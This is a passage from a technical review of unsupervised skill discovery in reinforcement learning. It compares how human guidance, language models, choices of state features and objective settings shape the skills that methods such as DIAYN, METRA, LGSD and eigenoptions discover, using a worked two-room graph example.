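The improvement came from the user matching each algorithm to the right factor. Splitting the state did not help by itself, since METRA did worse with two factors than with one. The two best results varied by more than 40 percentage points, so the difference between them means little. The style reward also helped, cutting the share of time steps in which the robot's thighs hit something from 4% to 0.03%. The skills then worked on the real robot without further training.

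All this requires someone who understands both the robot and the algorithms, though it requires no labels or recordings. Cathomen and colleagues list these decisions among the method's limitations.

Some researchers who want to rely less on experts have also split the state by hand. Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, trained 100 skills on a robot with 12 joints. When a single discriminator received the full state, most skills were stationary poses, and the 100 skills covered 22.2% of the range of velocities and body tilts. Coverage rose to 58.7% with separate discriminators for velocity, tilt and joints.

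### Recorded motions as a starting point

RGSD gets its guidance from recordings of people moving. It first trains an encoder μ that maps each body state to a direction. The training aims for directions that match within a recording and differ between recordings. Each recording's direction then serves as a skill label z.

The agent learns with DIAYN's reward, which in this setting becomes

$$r(s,z) = C + \kappa\, \mu(s)^\top z$$

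where C and κ are constants. The reward is highest when the agent's state points in the direction z. In 70% of training episodes, z is the direction of a recording, so the agent learns to imitate that recording. In the rest, z is a random direction and the agent has to work out a behaviour for it. Every episode starts from a posture in one of the recordings, which keeps the new behaviours close to the recorded ones.

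Rho and colleagues used 20 recordings of walking, running, sidestepping, moving backwards and punching from an existing motion-capture library. Each lasts two to five seconds, so together they contain at most 100 seconds of human movement. Gathering such data for a humanoid takes very little effort, but no such library exists for most robots.

They measured the distance between each method's running movements and the recorded ones. DIAYN scored 132.0 and METRA 140.3, while ASE, an imitation method, scored 11.3. This is a weak argument for guidance, because DIAYN and METRA were not given the recordings or trained to match them.

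In a better test, the humanoid had to reach random points in a 20 × 20 metre arena while moving sideways or backwards. The recordings of these movements contained no turns, so it had to discover how to turn. RGSD was the only method that reliably kept to the requested style. When a goal appeared in front of the humanoid during the backwards task, RGSD made it take a long detour to avoid walking forwards. With Meta-Motivo, an imitation method whose movements usually looked more natural than RGSD's, it walked forwards. RGSD still discovers only variations on single recordings, and combining two of them, such as walking while punching, remains future work.

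### Labels from someone who watches

A person who cannot describe a behaviour in advance may still recognise it. In SRSD, the method of Hussonnois and colleagues, the agent first explores without guidance. A person then watches short pieces of its behaviour and assigns each one to a category, such as "running", or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these categories, and each skill label includes one. The agent receives an extra reward, besides those for diversity and exploration, when the network correctly predicts the category in its skill label. The network works much like DIAYN's discriminator, except that people chose the categories.

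Earlier methods asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. Hussonnois and colleagues show that such comparisons become inefficient as the number of categories grows. Suppose half of all behaviour is irrelevant and the rest is spread evenly over n categories. A label is then informative half the time. A comparison is informative about a chosen category only if exactly the right kind of pair comes up, which by their formula has a probability of

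$$\frac{0.5}{n}\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{n}\right)$$

or 11% for four categories and 3% for sixteen.

In the main experiment, SRSD used 1,400 labels on each of four simulated bodies and was more likely than not to beat each competing method on a randomly chosen task. Even with 40 labels, its skills did better without further training than those of ComSD, an unguided method. However, a program computed these labels from the rewards of the same tasks later used for testing. SRSD therefore had information about the test that ComSD lacked, and the result mainly shows that SRSD uses this information well.

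The researchers also gave 400 labels themselves in a simple navigation task. This took about 20 minutes, or three seconds per label, and produced similar skills even though their labels differed from the program's 30% of the time. Labelling a walking robot would probably take longer because the labeller would have to watch short videos instead of glancing at a path on a map.

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use simpler labels and fewer of them. A person marks a piece of behaviour as bad, neutral or good. COLLIE builds on METRA's latent space, in which states a few steps apart lie close together, and assumes that nearby states are about equally desirable. It can then estimate the value of any state from its distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples:

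$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

This weight, which lies between 0 and 2, multiplies METRA's reward for each step.

In the two-room graph, the latent values used earlier run from −2 at a1 to 2 at b1. If a person labels a1 bad, the door neutral and b1 good, the weight is 0.60 at a3 and 1.40 at b3, although nobody labelled either state. A step from b3 can then earn more than twice as much reward as a step from a3, so the skills focus more on room B.

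In one test, a simulated ant had to treat half the plane as hazardous. The score was the number of safe squares the ant visited minus the number of hazardous ones. With 40 labels, COLLIE scored 1,333 and METRA scored −1,426. With ten labels, COLLIE still averaged 801, but its results varied widely between runs.

Again, a program produced the labels by applying a fixed rule. Anyone who can write that rule can also use it directly as the weight, and a version of COLLIE with a hand-written weight scored slightly higher, at 1,381. Labels are most useful for preferences that are hard to write as a rule, and these experiments don't test any.

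### Language models as judges

*Language Guided Skill Discovery* (LGSD; Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide whether two states differ in a way that matters. A hand-written program turns each state into a sentence, and GPT-4 then describes the state following the user's prompt. A second model converts the descriptions into lists of numbers. The distance between two descriptions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, which is 0 for identical descriptions. LGSD then trains skills much as METRA does, but measures each step by this distance, so a step that leaves the description unchanged earns no reward.

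For example, if the prompt for the two-room graph were "say which room the agent is in", the agent could earn a reward only by crossing between rooms.

The main experiment used a robot arm that started as far as possible from an object on a table. LGSD's skills moved the object 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as the next best method. Much of this result came from the prompt, which told GPT-4 to describe the distance between the arm and the object until the object moved, and then to describe how far the object had moved. This amounts to two hand-chosen subgoals, "reach the object" and "push it away", though LGSD made them much easier to write by accepting plain English. The unguided methods received the full state but no such hint.

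Yang and colleagues instead use a model to judge what is good and bad. Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score that is 1 for wanted states and usually 0 for unwanted ones. When the state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring function from a description of the task. With images, a model called CLIP checks whether the picture is closer to "agent stands normally" or to "agent flips over". With only those two phrases as guidance, the image-based cheetah flipped less than with any other method that learned to move around, and it covered about as much ground as with METRA.

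A hand-written score beat FoG at avoiding a hazardous area. To discourage flipping, the hand-written score subtracted a flipping reward from a running reward, and the cheetah hardly learned to move. A language model helps most with instructions like "don't flip", which are easy to say but hard to turn into a formula. FoG also taught a humanoid to look "twisted" or "stretched", which would be even harder to define.

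But the model's score cannot replace the diversity reward. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on the score alone, it learned nothing useful.

### Subgoals from a language model

A language model can also propose the subgoals themselves. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Their method, ELLM, repeats these steps:

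1. A program describes in words what the agent can see.
2. A language model receives this description, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?", and suggests goals such as chopping down a tree.
3. ELLM removes goals the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. After each action, another program describes what happened. If this description is close enough in meaning to one of the goals, the agent receives a reward.

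A person writes the two describing programs, the verb list and two example prompts, and sets the threshold for "close enough". This takes more work than writing a prompt alone, but the person does not have to list the goals.

Of the suggested goals, 64.9% were sensible and achievable in the situation. Another 13.6% did not fit the situation and 16.4% went against common sense. The remaining 5% were impossible in Crafter, though many of these, such as building a house, would have been sensible elsewhere. Agents trained this way usually did as well as or better than the alternatives on later tasks.

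These subgoals seem to be human knowledge taken from text rather than discoveries. Du and colleagues describe their method as using "background knowledge from text corpora", and the suggestion to build a house cannot have come from experience of Crafter, where nobody can build one. If the door in the two-room graph were called "blick", a bottleneck method would still find it, but a language model would have lost its main clue. Du and colleagues point out that people depend on such clues too, and explore video games far less well when the objects no longer look like keys, ladders or snakes.

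The agent discovers how to reach a subgoal and, by trying, whether it is possible at all. Language models may still replace the designer, even if they don't discover subgoals in the sense that bottleneck methods do. Nobody wrote their training text for Crafter, and the same model can suggest goals for many other environments. This fits the idea of knowledge that people write down once and reuse everywhere. But Crafter resembles a game that people have written about extensively, so its results may not carry over to environments with no such literature. Klissarov and colleagues sensibly treat large pre-trained models as a source of structure separate from the agent's own experience.

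An agent given a subgoal also still has most of its learning to do. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a task in words is not enough for an agent to learn the parts, and adds frequent rewards for progress within each one. *MaestroMotif* (2024), which designs skills with AI help for the complex dungeon game NetHack, describes a related problem. A general reward based on a model's feedback helped the agent play but did not contain enough context to define separate skills.

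### What guidance costs

Researchers who prefer unguided discovery object that guidance limits what an agent can find. Klissarov and colleagues note that a fixed set of options can exclude the best behaviour, and give the example of a robot whose door-opening skill fails on a door that sticks.

Some reported results support the concern that human guidance can limit what an agent learns. In the ANYmal-D experiments, the symmetry rule stopped the robot from learning to lift one foot at a time. Without the rule, it learned to lift one foot, though not the others. LGSD's prompts can confine an ant to half the plane, which is deliberate but would be a problem if the other half later mattered. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that SRSD learns only skills that mean something to humans, although they consider this desirable.

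Other results suggest that guidance more often widens what an agent finds in practice. LGSD ruled out most differences between states, yet its robot arm moved the object to many more places than the unguided methods did. RGSD found ways of turning that were not in its recordings. When most of the plane was safe, COLLIE scored 1,149 and METRA 1,179, so guidance barely lowered COLLIE's score even where it was hardly needed. No experiment runs long enough for an unguided method to find everything, even if it may be able to in principle.

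The second objection is that a person has to supply the guidance again for each new domain:

| Guidance | Amount in the experiments | Needed for a new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, symmetries and style | No count reported | New factors and style reward; new symmetries for a new body |
| Recorded motions | 20 clips, at most 100 seconds in total | Clips that suit the new body |
| Category labels | 40 to 1,400 | New categories and labels |
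| Good, neutral or bad labels | 10 to 100 | New labels |
| Language model as judge | A prompt or two short phrases | A new prompt, and for LGSD a new program to describe states |
| Language model proposing subgoals | Two example prompts and a verb list | New describing programs and verbs |

This objection is correct, and none of these methods would work in a new environment with nothing changed. But they need little human guidance. If judging a piece of behaviour takes three seconds, 40 labels take two minutes, much less than the time needed to write and test a reward function. The main uncertainty is whether real users can guide an agent with so little effort, since programs gave nearly all the labels and the only human labellers were researchers who knew the task well.

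Guidance also did not solve the hardest problems. When Cathomen and colleagues added a box to the robot's surroundings and made its position one of the factors, the robot seldom learned to walk to the box before trying to push it, and often crashed into it. It also did not learn to avoid obstacles. They concluded that the robot needed more guidance, such as a planned series of easier tasks, though a better unguided objective might also work.

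However, an agent doesn't have to obey its guidance. In *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, Jain and Grossmann (2025) include a language model's suggested action in the agent's observations and let the agent learn when to follow it. In the hardest of three small test environments, this raised the final success rate by 71% relative to an agent without suggestions. Bad advice slows such an agent somewhat but does not put any behaviour out of reach.

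## Does the choice of state features decide what is found?

Guidance makes a person's judgement explicit. Critics of unguided discovery suspect that the same judgement often enters unstated, through the choice of state features. Before the algorithm runs, someone has already decided whether the state of a simulated ant includes its position, its joint angles or the forces on its feet. If the skills mostly reflect that decision, discovery has only moved the designer's work to an earlier stage.

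### Adding a switch to the two-room graph

Suppose the agent in the two-room graph also carries a lamp. It can switch the lamp on or off anywhere, and the lamp affects nothing else. A state now consists of a position and a lamp setting, so the graph has 14 states, made up of one copy of the original seven with the lamp off and another with it on. An extra edge joins each state to the state with the same position in the other copy.

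Two DIAYN skills can wander over the whole graph in exactly the same way, except that one keeps the lamp off and the other keeps it on. The lamp identifies the skill in every state, so both skills receive ln 2 per step, the highest discriminator reward that two equally likely skills can get. Any two skills that keep to separate groups of states receive the same reward. There are 63 ways to divide the original seven states into two groups and 8,191 ways to divide the 14, and very few of them relate to rooms.

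The entropy bonus helps skills in separate rooms much less here than in the earlier example, where it gave them 16% more than skills that sat still in neighbouring states. Skills that keep to separate rooms can flip the switch at random and total 0.832 per step, against 0.813 for the lamp skills. This 2% lead is calculated without the walk to room B, which takes one skill through states that the other uses constantly. Flipping a switch takes a single step, so the lamp skills earn more in short episodes.

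Six lamps would be enough to distinguish 64 skills without the agent ever leaving a1. A robot's joints can do the same. The ant robot has eight, and keeping each one either bent or straight gives 256 poses. When Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021) trained DIAYN on the half-cheetah in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, many of the skills just held a pose, yet the discriminator could tell such poses apart more than 90% of the time.

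The graph Laplacian handles the lamp differently. Give ordinary edges a weight of 1 and the flipping edges a weight of ε, so that a stiff switch that responds to one press in ten has ε = 0.1. Now take the vector e that is 1 wherever the lamp is on and −1 wherever it is off. Neighbouring positions have the same value, so only the flipping edge contributes. In any state with the lamp on,

$$(Le)(s) = \varepsilon\,\bigl(1 - (-1)\bigr) = 2\varepsilon$$

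This makes e an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2ε. The pattern that separates the two rooms still has eigenvalue 0.268, so the lamp's eigenvector comes first if ε is below about 0.134. The first eigenoption then presses the switch until the lamp comes on and stops, wherever the agent is. With an easy switch (ε = 1), the lamp's eigenvalue is 2, and the two useful patterns from the original graph, with eigenvalues 0.268 and 1.59, still come before it.

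Eigenoptions therefore work despite an irrelevant feature that changes easily, but not despite one that changes slowly. Lintunen and Machado's remedy for the slow cars in Freeway is to attend to what the agent controls. This would not help with the lamp, which the agent does control.

Minimum cuts have a similar weakness. The minimum cut between a1 with the lamp off and b1 with the lamp on runs along the doorway if ε is above 1/3, but it separates the two lamp settings if ε is below 1/4.

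METRA measures distance in steps, whether those steps move the agent or change an object. A skill can therefore earn at most 1 for switching the lamp, but up to 4 for crossing from a1 to b1. If the lamp were replaced with a dial that had ten positions, each one step from the next, turning the dial all the way would take nine steps and could earn 9, more than the crossing.

The lamp is irrelevant only if no task involves it. In Şimşek and Barto's Playroom, the agent was supposed to learn to use a light switch, among other things. If the door opened only when the lamp was on, the state graph would have a different shape and an agent could discover the connection. But the graph cannot show that somebody will want the light on for its own sake.

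### The x-y prior

A person can settle the matter by restricting what the discriminator sees. It then receives some function f(s) in place of the state s, and the reward becomes

$$r_z(s) = \log q(z \mid f(s)) - \log p(z)$$

If f keeps only the agent's position in the two-room graph, the lamp skills look identical and earn 0, while skills in separate rooms still earn ln 2. For walking robots, f usually returns only the horizontal position, a choice called the x-y prior.

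Eysenbach and colleagues used such a prior only once, for the ant's five waypoints, where it improved the results. They acknowledged that it was a way of adding supervision. It suited the task very well, because reaching waypoints depends on position and little else.

The prior was more important for DADS. Sharma and colleagues, who named the prior, used it for both DADS and DIAYN in all their numerical comparisons on the ant, and considered it necessary for DIAYN to be competitive at navigation. DADS therefore also had the prior in its planning tests. In the test with a sparse reward, an ordinary agent trained to reach goals could not navigate at all, while the DADS planner did about as well as it did with a frequent reward, up to a distance of about 20 metres.

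This is a strong result for sparse rewards, but every goal was a position on the floor, and the prior already gave position special importance.

The same experiments also show that the discovery method matters as well as the features. With the same x-y priors and meta-controllers, the ant reached its goals using DADS skills but failed using DIAYN skills. Sharma and colleagues attribute the failure to DIAYN's skills being too erratic to chain together, since an ant running the same skill twice could end up in quite different places.

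It is less clear how DADS does without the prior. Sharma and colleagues found that its skills were already more consistent than DIAYN's, and that adding the prior made them more so. In Park and colleagues' tests for LSD, however, both methods learned only poses without the prior, and the ant's state changed less between the start and end of an episode than it did under random actions. The two teams used different code and settings, which may explain the disagreement.

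### Taking the prior away

The most direct measurement comes from Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution Is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*. They compared methods like DIAYN and DADS with "quality diversity" algorithms, which evolve a large collection of policies by dividing possible behaviours into cells and keeping the best policy found for each. A person must define the cells, and for an ant on an open plane Chalumeau and colleagues used its final x-y position. For a fair comparison, they also gave DIAYN and DADS the x-y position as a prior.

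The ant was also trained without the prior. Its task reward was for saving energy, which on its own favors standing still, and DIAYN or DADS added a diversity reward. Each method trained for two hours on one graphics processor, with five runs. Coverage was the number of regions of the plane, out of 1,024, that the ant could reach by the end of an episode. Removing the prior reduced coverage by 40% for DIAYN and by about 75% for DADS.

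Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers measured variety in x and y, the same quantities that the prior singles out. A count of different poses might have risen instead. The researchers also expect the prior to matter less when the task reward encourages exploration. Still, most tests of a simulated ant measure where it goes, and on those tests two well-chosen features can improve results more than a change of algorithm.

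The prior also limits what can be found, as Park and colleagues point out. A discriminator given only x and y cannot distinguish an ant turning on the spot from one standing still, so turning earns no reward. LSD, which did not use the prior on the ant, could find rotations and flips.

### Position in the policy, the units and the simulator

The choice of features also affects skill discovery in less obvious ways, such as through the policy's input. Researchers often leave the robot's position out of the policy's input but give it to the discriminator. The robot then has to move the same way wherever it is, so a skill learned near the starting point should keep working further away.

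Park and colleagues tested a version of DIAYN with this change in a toy world whose entire state is a position. With goals up to 10 units away along each axis, the modified version reached all of them and plain DIAYN reached 41%. With goals up to 40 units away, the modified version reached 35% and plain DIAYN reached 12%. The comparison is imperfect because plain DIAYN trained from random starting points, while the modified version always started from the same one. LSD reached every goal at both distances without hiding anything. GenDa's encoder is a learned version of the change made to DIAYN.

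The units of the state features also affect which skills LSD finds. LSD measures the distance between raw states, so recording position in centimetres instead of metres would make the same walk count for a hundred times as much. To reduce this effect, Park and colleagues rescaled each feature by how much it varied over 10,000 episodes of random actions. Anyone can apply this rule to a new robot, but it still favours some skills over others. A feature that random actions barely change gets a small scale, so a large change in it later counts heavily. An ant moving at random doesn't get far, so LSD can earn a lot of reward by making it travel. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the rescaled state space still affects which skills LSD learns.

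Choosing a simulator also means choosing state features. The ant in the DIAYN experiments has 111 numbers in its state. Klemsdal and colleagues used an ant with the same total and found that 84 of the numbers were always zero. The other 27 describe the ant's body and its velocities, but not its horizontal position. The ant that Park and colleagues used for METRA has 29 numbers, and the two extra are x and y. Their half-cheetah has 18, compared with 17 in the earlier study.

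So DIAYN without the prior probably had no access to the ant's position, and the prior added this information as well as narrowing the input. The humanoid's state in Rho and colleagues' tests also lacked absolute position. Because state features can differ between papers, their results on "the ant" or "the humanoid" are not always for the same problem.

### What good features were worth in Montezuma's Revenge

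*Go-Explore* gives an idea of how much a good state description can help when rewards are sparse, because its archive depends on which screens count as the same situation.

Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore shrinks each screen to a tiny greyscale picture and treats screens that shrink to the same picture as one situation. It averaged a little over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge this way. Hand-coded features such as the room and the position raised the average to 666,474, about 15 times as much. In Pitfall!, none of the four learning agents in Lintunen and Machado's comparison scored above zero, while Go-Explore with domain knowledge averaged almost 60,000.

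These numbers support the sceptics, since designer knowledge multiplied the score, but the algorithm also scored well in Montezuma's Revenge without it. The lower score is about nine times the human score in that comparison, and it required no key detector, only a rule for shrinking pictures that works on any game. In *First return, then explore*, the algorithm adjusts the amount of shrinking automatically, and its average score without domain knowledge stayed at about the same level.

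### Learning the features from an expert

Klemsdal and colleagues object that choosing f by hand defeats the purpose of unsupervised learning, which is to reduce manual design. Their alternative is to learn f from examples of good behaviour:

1. Record ten episodes of an expert and compare them with the states that random actions produce.
2. Train a linear map that compresses each state to three or five numbers, together with a classifier that uses those numbers to guess whether a state came from the expert.
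3. Discard the classifier and keep the map as f.
4. Run DIAYN as usual, but show its discriminator only f(s).

The agent does not imitate the expert. It only learns skills that differ in the ways that make expert behaviour recognisable. Klemsdal and colleagues trained 50 skills on each of three bodies and measured how far each skill moved the body along its track. This table gives the range from the furthest backwards to the furthest forwards, averaged over five runs:

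| Body | Full state | Three learned features | Five learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | −9.7 to 76.6 | −88.6 to 99.0 | −129.0 to 121.2 |
| Hopper | −1.0 to 3.7 | −4.3 to 10.1 | −3.1 to 7.0 |
| Ant | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

The half-cheetah's best backward skill covered 186 units, even though the expert was trained with a reward for running forwards. The learned features made running recognisable, and the agent found by itself how to run backwards. Most skills were still dull, though. Even with five learned features, the middle half of the half-cheetah's skills ended within about seven units of the start.

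The ant hardly moved, although a good one covers hundreds of units in the same time. Klemsdal and colleagues found that the learned map had picked up the ant's forward velocity, as intended, but also the velocities of all eight joints, which differ between an expert and a random agent too. Twitching one joint is much easier than coordinating eight, so the ant learned skills that could be told apart by their twitches. The learned features were supposed to remove the lamp problem, but it occurred here too.

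The method also needs an expert. In these experiments the expert was an agent that had already learned the task from an ordinary reward, which somebody had to write before discovery began. Relying on such an expert makes sense only if solving one task helps with others, or if a person can demonstrate the behaviour more easily than describe it.

### Learning the features without an expert

Chalumeau and colleagues also tested whether an algorithm could define its own behaviour cells. The task was to make an ant run forwards in as many different gaits as possible. For the hand-designed version, they described a gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. This is a property of a whole episode, so DIAYN's discriminator, which takes one state at a time as input, could not have used it.

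An algorithm called AURORA received no such description. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each episode into a few numbers (five in these tests) and tries to reconstruct the episode from them. Policies with similar numbers then compete for the same place in the collection. Each collection's score was the total reward of its best policies across all the foot-contact cells. AURORA reached 64% of the score of MAP-Elites, the equivalent algorithm with hand-designed cells. When both also used gradients to improve their policies, AURORA reached 80%.

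That comparison favours the hand-designed cells, which are based on foot contact, because the score uses them. Chalumeau and colleagues then changed the strength of gravity or weakened one of the ant's legs, and let each algorithm pick its best existing policy for the new conditions. Of the two versions that use gradients, the one with learned cells adapted better than the one with hand-designed cells at every strength of gravity and in 80% of the tests with a weakened leg.

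In AURORA, the designer still chooses which data the autoencoder compresses and how many numbers it compresses them into. The autoencoder is also trained to preserve whatever varies a lot, relevant or not, so a flickering lamp could take up part of the five-number code. The approach also needs a fast simulator. AURORA averaged 1.2 billion steps in two hours, while DIAYN took ten million in the same time.

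METRA's results from camera images are stronger counter-evidence, because an image contains much that is unrelated to walking. Park and colleagues state that they used no prior knowledge, but they coloured the floor. On a uniform floor, two places could produce the same image. METRA's φ would then have to give them the same value, and no skill could get any reward for going from one to the other.

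The coloured floor helped, but less than the x-y prior does. It makes position visible among thousands of other pixel values, while the prior discards everything except position. DIAYN and LSD made almost no progress on the same floor, so METRA still had to learn to pick out position. Many real streets and buildings also look different from place to place, so a robot outside the laboratory might not need a coloured floor.

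METRA also did best at reaching goals in a simulated kitchen, where the tests involved objects such as a kettle, a microwave and a light switch. The kitchen is a useful check because success there does not depend on covering ground. (Methods that simply look for novelty also did reasonably well in it, so the case for METRA rests mainly on the walking robots.)

METRA replaces the designer's choice of features with a general rule, which is to represent whatever takes the most steps to change. For a walking robot, that is its position. In a building where the robot also controls the heating, warming a cold room might take longer than walking across the building, and METRA could use part of its small latent space for temperature, which may or may not be useful for the robot's purpose.

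Bagaria and colleagues' agent selects features separately for each subgoal, so it doesn't need one set that suits them all. With ten lamps in the two-room graph, a method that defines subgoals as complete states would have 1,024 versions of the door, one for each combination of lamp settings. A door subgoal that ignores the lamps needs only one version, and another subgoal can still be about a lamp. Their agent explored Montezuma's Revenge quickly from images, which suggests that this approach can work without a hand-written list of rooms, positions and keys. The designer still decides how the network turns an image into candidate features, but that decision does not have to be specific to any one game.

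## Do the objective and its settings favour some subgoals over others?

Two researchers can give their methods identical state features and still get different subgoals, because each method ranks behaviours by its own objective. The two-room graph shows this well, since its only feature is the agent's position:

| Method | Result on the two-room graph | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | One subgoal, the door d | Journeys between rooms |
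| First two eigenoptions | One ends at a1 or a2, the other at b1 or b2 | Goals far from the start |
| DIAYN with two skills | One wanders in room A, the other in room B, and both avoid d | Staying in one region |
| METRA | From a1, the best-paid skill ends at b1 or b2 | Covering as much distance as possible |

Each result is correct by its own objective, and each objective amounts to a guess about future tasks. Basic betweenness gives all journeys equal weight. Only six of the graph's 21 pairs of states lie within a single room, so with equal weights most journeys use the door. Eigenoptions and METRA both favour distant goals, although later eigenoptions also end at nearer places, including the door.

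DIAYN rests on a guess that the agent's region will matter but its position within that region will not. Its skills can still pass through the same places on the way to different regions. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a hallway that led to a large room, and the skills all went down the hallway before spreading out. A task with its goal at the door would gain little from either skill in the table, because neither stays at the door.

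Methods that make the same assumption about tasks can still choose different subgoals. According to Klissarov and colleagues, Ivanov and others (2025) look for options that minimise the average number of decisions between any two states. On the two-room graph this average is 2.19. The best single shortcut, if the agent can use it in both directions, joins the far corners a1 and b1 and lowers the average to 1.71. Betweenness also treats all journeys as equally likely, but it selects the door as the subgoal.

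### Borders, landings and survival

DIAYN's entropy bonus favours regions with short borders. Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that, on a grid, a skill loses a quarter of its entropy in each cell next to the other skill's region, because it has to give up one of its four moves there.

Suppose two skills split a grid of 4 × 8 cells equally. If the border is parallel to the short side, each skill has 4 border cells out of 16 and earns 0.823 per step, counting both the discriminator's reward and the bonus at its usual weight of 0.1. If the border is parallel to the long side, each skill has 8 border cells and earns 0.814. A doorway makes an even shorter border, so DIAYN tends to divide a building at its doors, which bottleneck methods use as destinations. But the difference in this example is only about 1% of the reward, and on a robot with many joints other differences could easily outweigh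 it.

DADS discourages flips because, as Sharma and colleagues explain, a half-cheetah's landing is hard to predict. They report that their ant rarely flipped over and their humanoid learned stable ways of walking. In contrast, DIAYN's half-cheetah learned flips, and METRA's camera-based cheetah flipped in most episodes. Anyone with a real robot would probably welcome DADS's bias against flips, but it would be a handicap if the task were to do one. Eysenbach and colleagues were able to imitate a flip with a DIAYN skill.

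The DADS objective itself, though, penalises randomness only when it makes one skill's landing look like another's. Suppose one skill always lands in state X, while another lands in Y or W with equal probability. The landing always identifies the skill, so both earn the full ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the second skill lands in X or Y instead, it earns 0.69 at Y but ln(2/3) ≈ −0.41 at X, for an average of 0.14. Scattered landings are also hard to model, and a prediction model that fits badly lowers the reward, which may be part of the reason flips do poorly.

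DIAYN also rewards the agent for staying alive. With N equally likely skills, the −log p(z) term in its reward adds ln N at every step, or 3.9 for 50 skills. A skill that the discriminator always recognises therefore earns about 3,900 in an episode of 1,000 steps, but only 390 if the episode ends after 100.

This suits the hopper, whose episode ends when it falls over, but not mountain car, a standard task in which a car must build up speed to get out of a valley as soon as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues note that the term can be removed in such environments. The change is small, but it requires a person to know something about the task, namely whether the end of an episode means success or failure.

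### What the settings change

**Number of skills.** The number of skills decides how finely DIAYN can divide the states. On the two-room graph, two skills can cover a room each, while seven can cover a state each. In one of Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, an agent had to reach 25 evenly spaced goals in a square box, and its reward rose with the number of skills it could choose from. In 600 imitation tasks, 50 skills followed the expert more closely than 5. Sharma and colleagues found that a continuous label made of two numbers gave the ant more varied paths than 20 separate skills did, and worked better for planning. A person who knows little about the task can therefore choose a large number, as with eigenoptions, where having too few is the main danger.

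Eysenbach and colleagues set the weight of the entropy bonus to 0.1, except in a separate test where they varied it for a point moving in a box. With a low weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left much of the box unexplored. A higher weight improved coverage, but an even higher one made the skills hard to tell apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues set the duration of a skill separately for each task. They hold a skill ten times as long for the ant's waypoints as for the half-cheetah's hurdles, and report no comparison with other values. A suitable duration depends on how far apart the decisions in a task are, so choosing it probably builds in more task knowledge than choosing the number of skills does.

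**Stopping rule.** According to Klissarov and colleagues, options commonly stop either after a fixed number of steps or with a constant probability at each step. The two rules can have the same average duration but lead to different places. For example, the eigenoption from a1 to the far corner of room B takes four steps. With a limit of five steps, it always arrives. With a 20% chance of stopping after each step, the rule that the Atari agent Wayfarer uses, it stops at a3 20% of the time, at the door 16% and at b3 13%, so it reaches the far corner only 51% of the time.

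Option-critic, a method from 2017, also learns when to stop each option, training both the options and their stopping rules on the task's own reward. Klissarov and colleagues report that its options often shrink to a single step, or that one option runs for the whole episode. Primitive actions are enough to solve any task, so the reward alone does little to favour longer options. Option-critic's inventors added a penalty for switching options, but someone has to choose its size.

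**Discount factor.** Machado and colleagues note that the discount used to learn an eigenoption can be chosen freely but affects its time scale. It can also change where the option ends. One of the less smooth eigenvectors of the two-room graph, with eigenvalue 3.73, is 1 at a1 and a2, −2.73 at a3, 0 at d, 2.73 at b3, and −1 at b1 and b2. To get from a1 to the peak at b3, the agent must first go downhill, and the total reward is

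$$-3.73 + 2.73\gamma + 2.73\gamma^2$$

This is positive only if γ is above about 0.77. With γ = 0.9, the option leads from a1 into the other room, and with γ = 0.5, it stops immediately at a1. In their Atari tests, Machado and colleagues set γ to 0, so each option used only one-step lookahead.

With its published threshold, L-Cut rejects the door in the two-room graph because the rooms are too small. In Taxi, however, it did no worse than plain Q-learning under any combination of its two main thresholds. Other methods have thresholds that are harder to judge. Skill chaining, which Klissarov and colleagues also cover, builds options backwards from a goal. Each new option aims for the states from which the option built before it is likely to succeed, and a person sets the required probability of success. A lenient threshold gives each new option a larger target but makes the option that runs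 after it more likely to fail.

### Three tasks, three winners

These preferences matter more because no single way of ranking subgoals is best for every task. Klissarov and colleagues compare the problem to the no-free-lunch theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), which implies that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A rule for choosing subgoals can therefore help only if it tends to suit the tasks.

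Suppose an agent in the two-room graph chooses at random among all the primitive actions and options available in its current state. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, even in the middle of an option. This table gives the average number of steps to the goal, counting every step inside an option:

| Task | No options | Door option | First two eigenoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a2 to a1, in the same room | 7.7 | 14.5 | 9.2 |
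| From b1 to a1, across the door | 38.3 | 26.6 | 11.6 |
| From a1 to the door | 13.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

Eigenoptions are best for crossing between rooms, and the door option is slightly better for reaching the door. Both slow the agent down when the goal is in the same room. Eigenoptions reduced the number of decisions in that task, but a wasted trip to the other room counts as one decision and takes four steps. DIAYN's skill for room A is best for the same-room task. An agent that wanders only within room A gets from a2 to a1 in 3 steps on average, but it could never reach a goal in room B.

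A rule can help even if it matches the tasks only loosely. If tasks were a mixture of the first two rows, the door option would help on average as long as fewer than about 63% of them stayed in the same room. For the eigenoptions, the limit is about 95%, because they add only 1.5 steps when they don't help and save almost 27 when they do.

*When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?*, by Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, shows more generally that in deterministic environments with sparse rewards, skills improve learning less when solutions are harder to compress. In the two-room graph, every route from a1 or a2 to b1 or b2 contains the same steps from a3 through the door to b3, so a single option can replace those steps in every route. A route between two states in the same room is only one step long, so there is nothing to compress.

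### Correct doorways can slow learning

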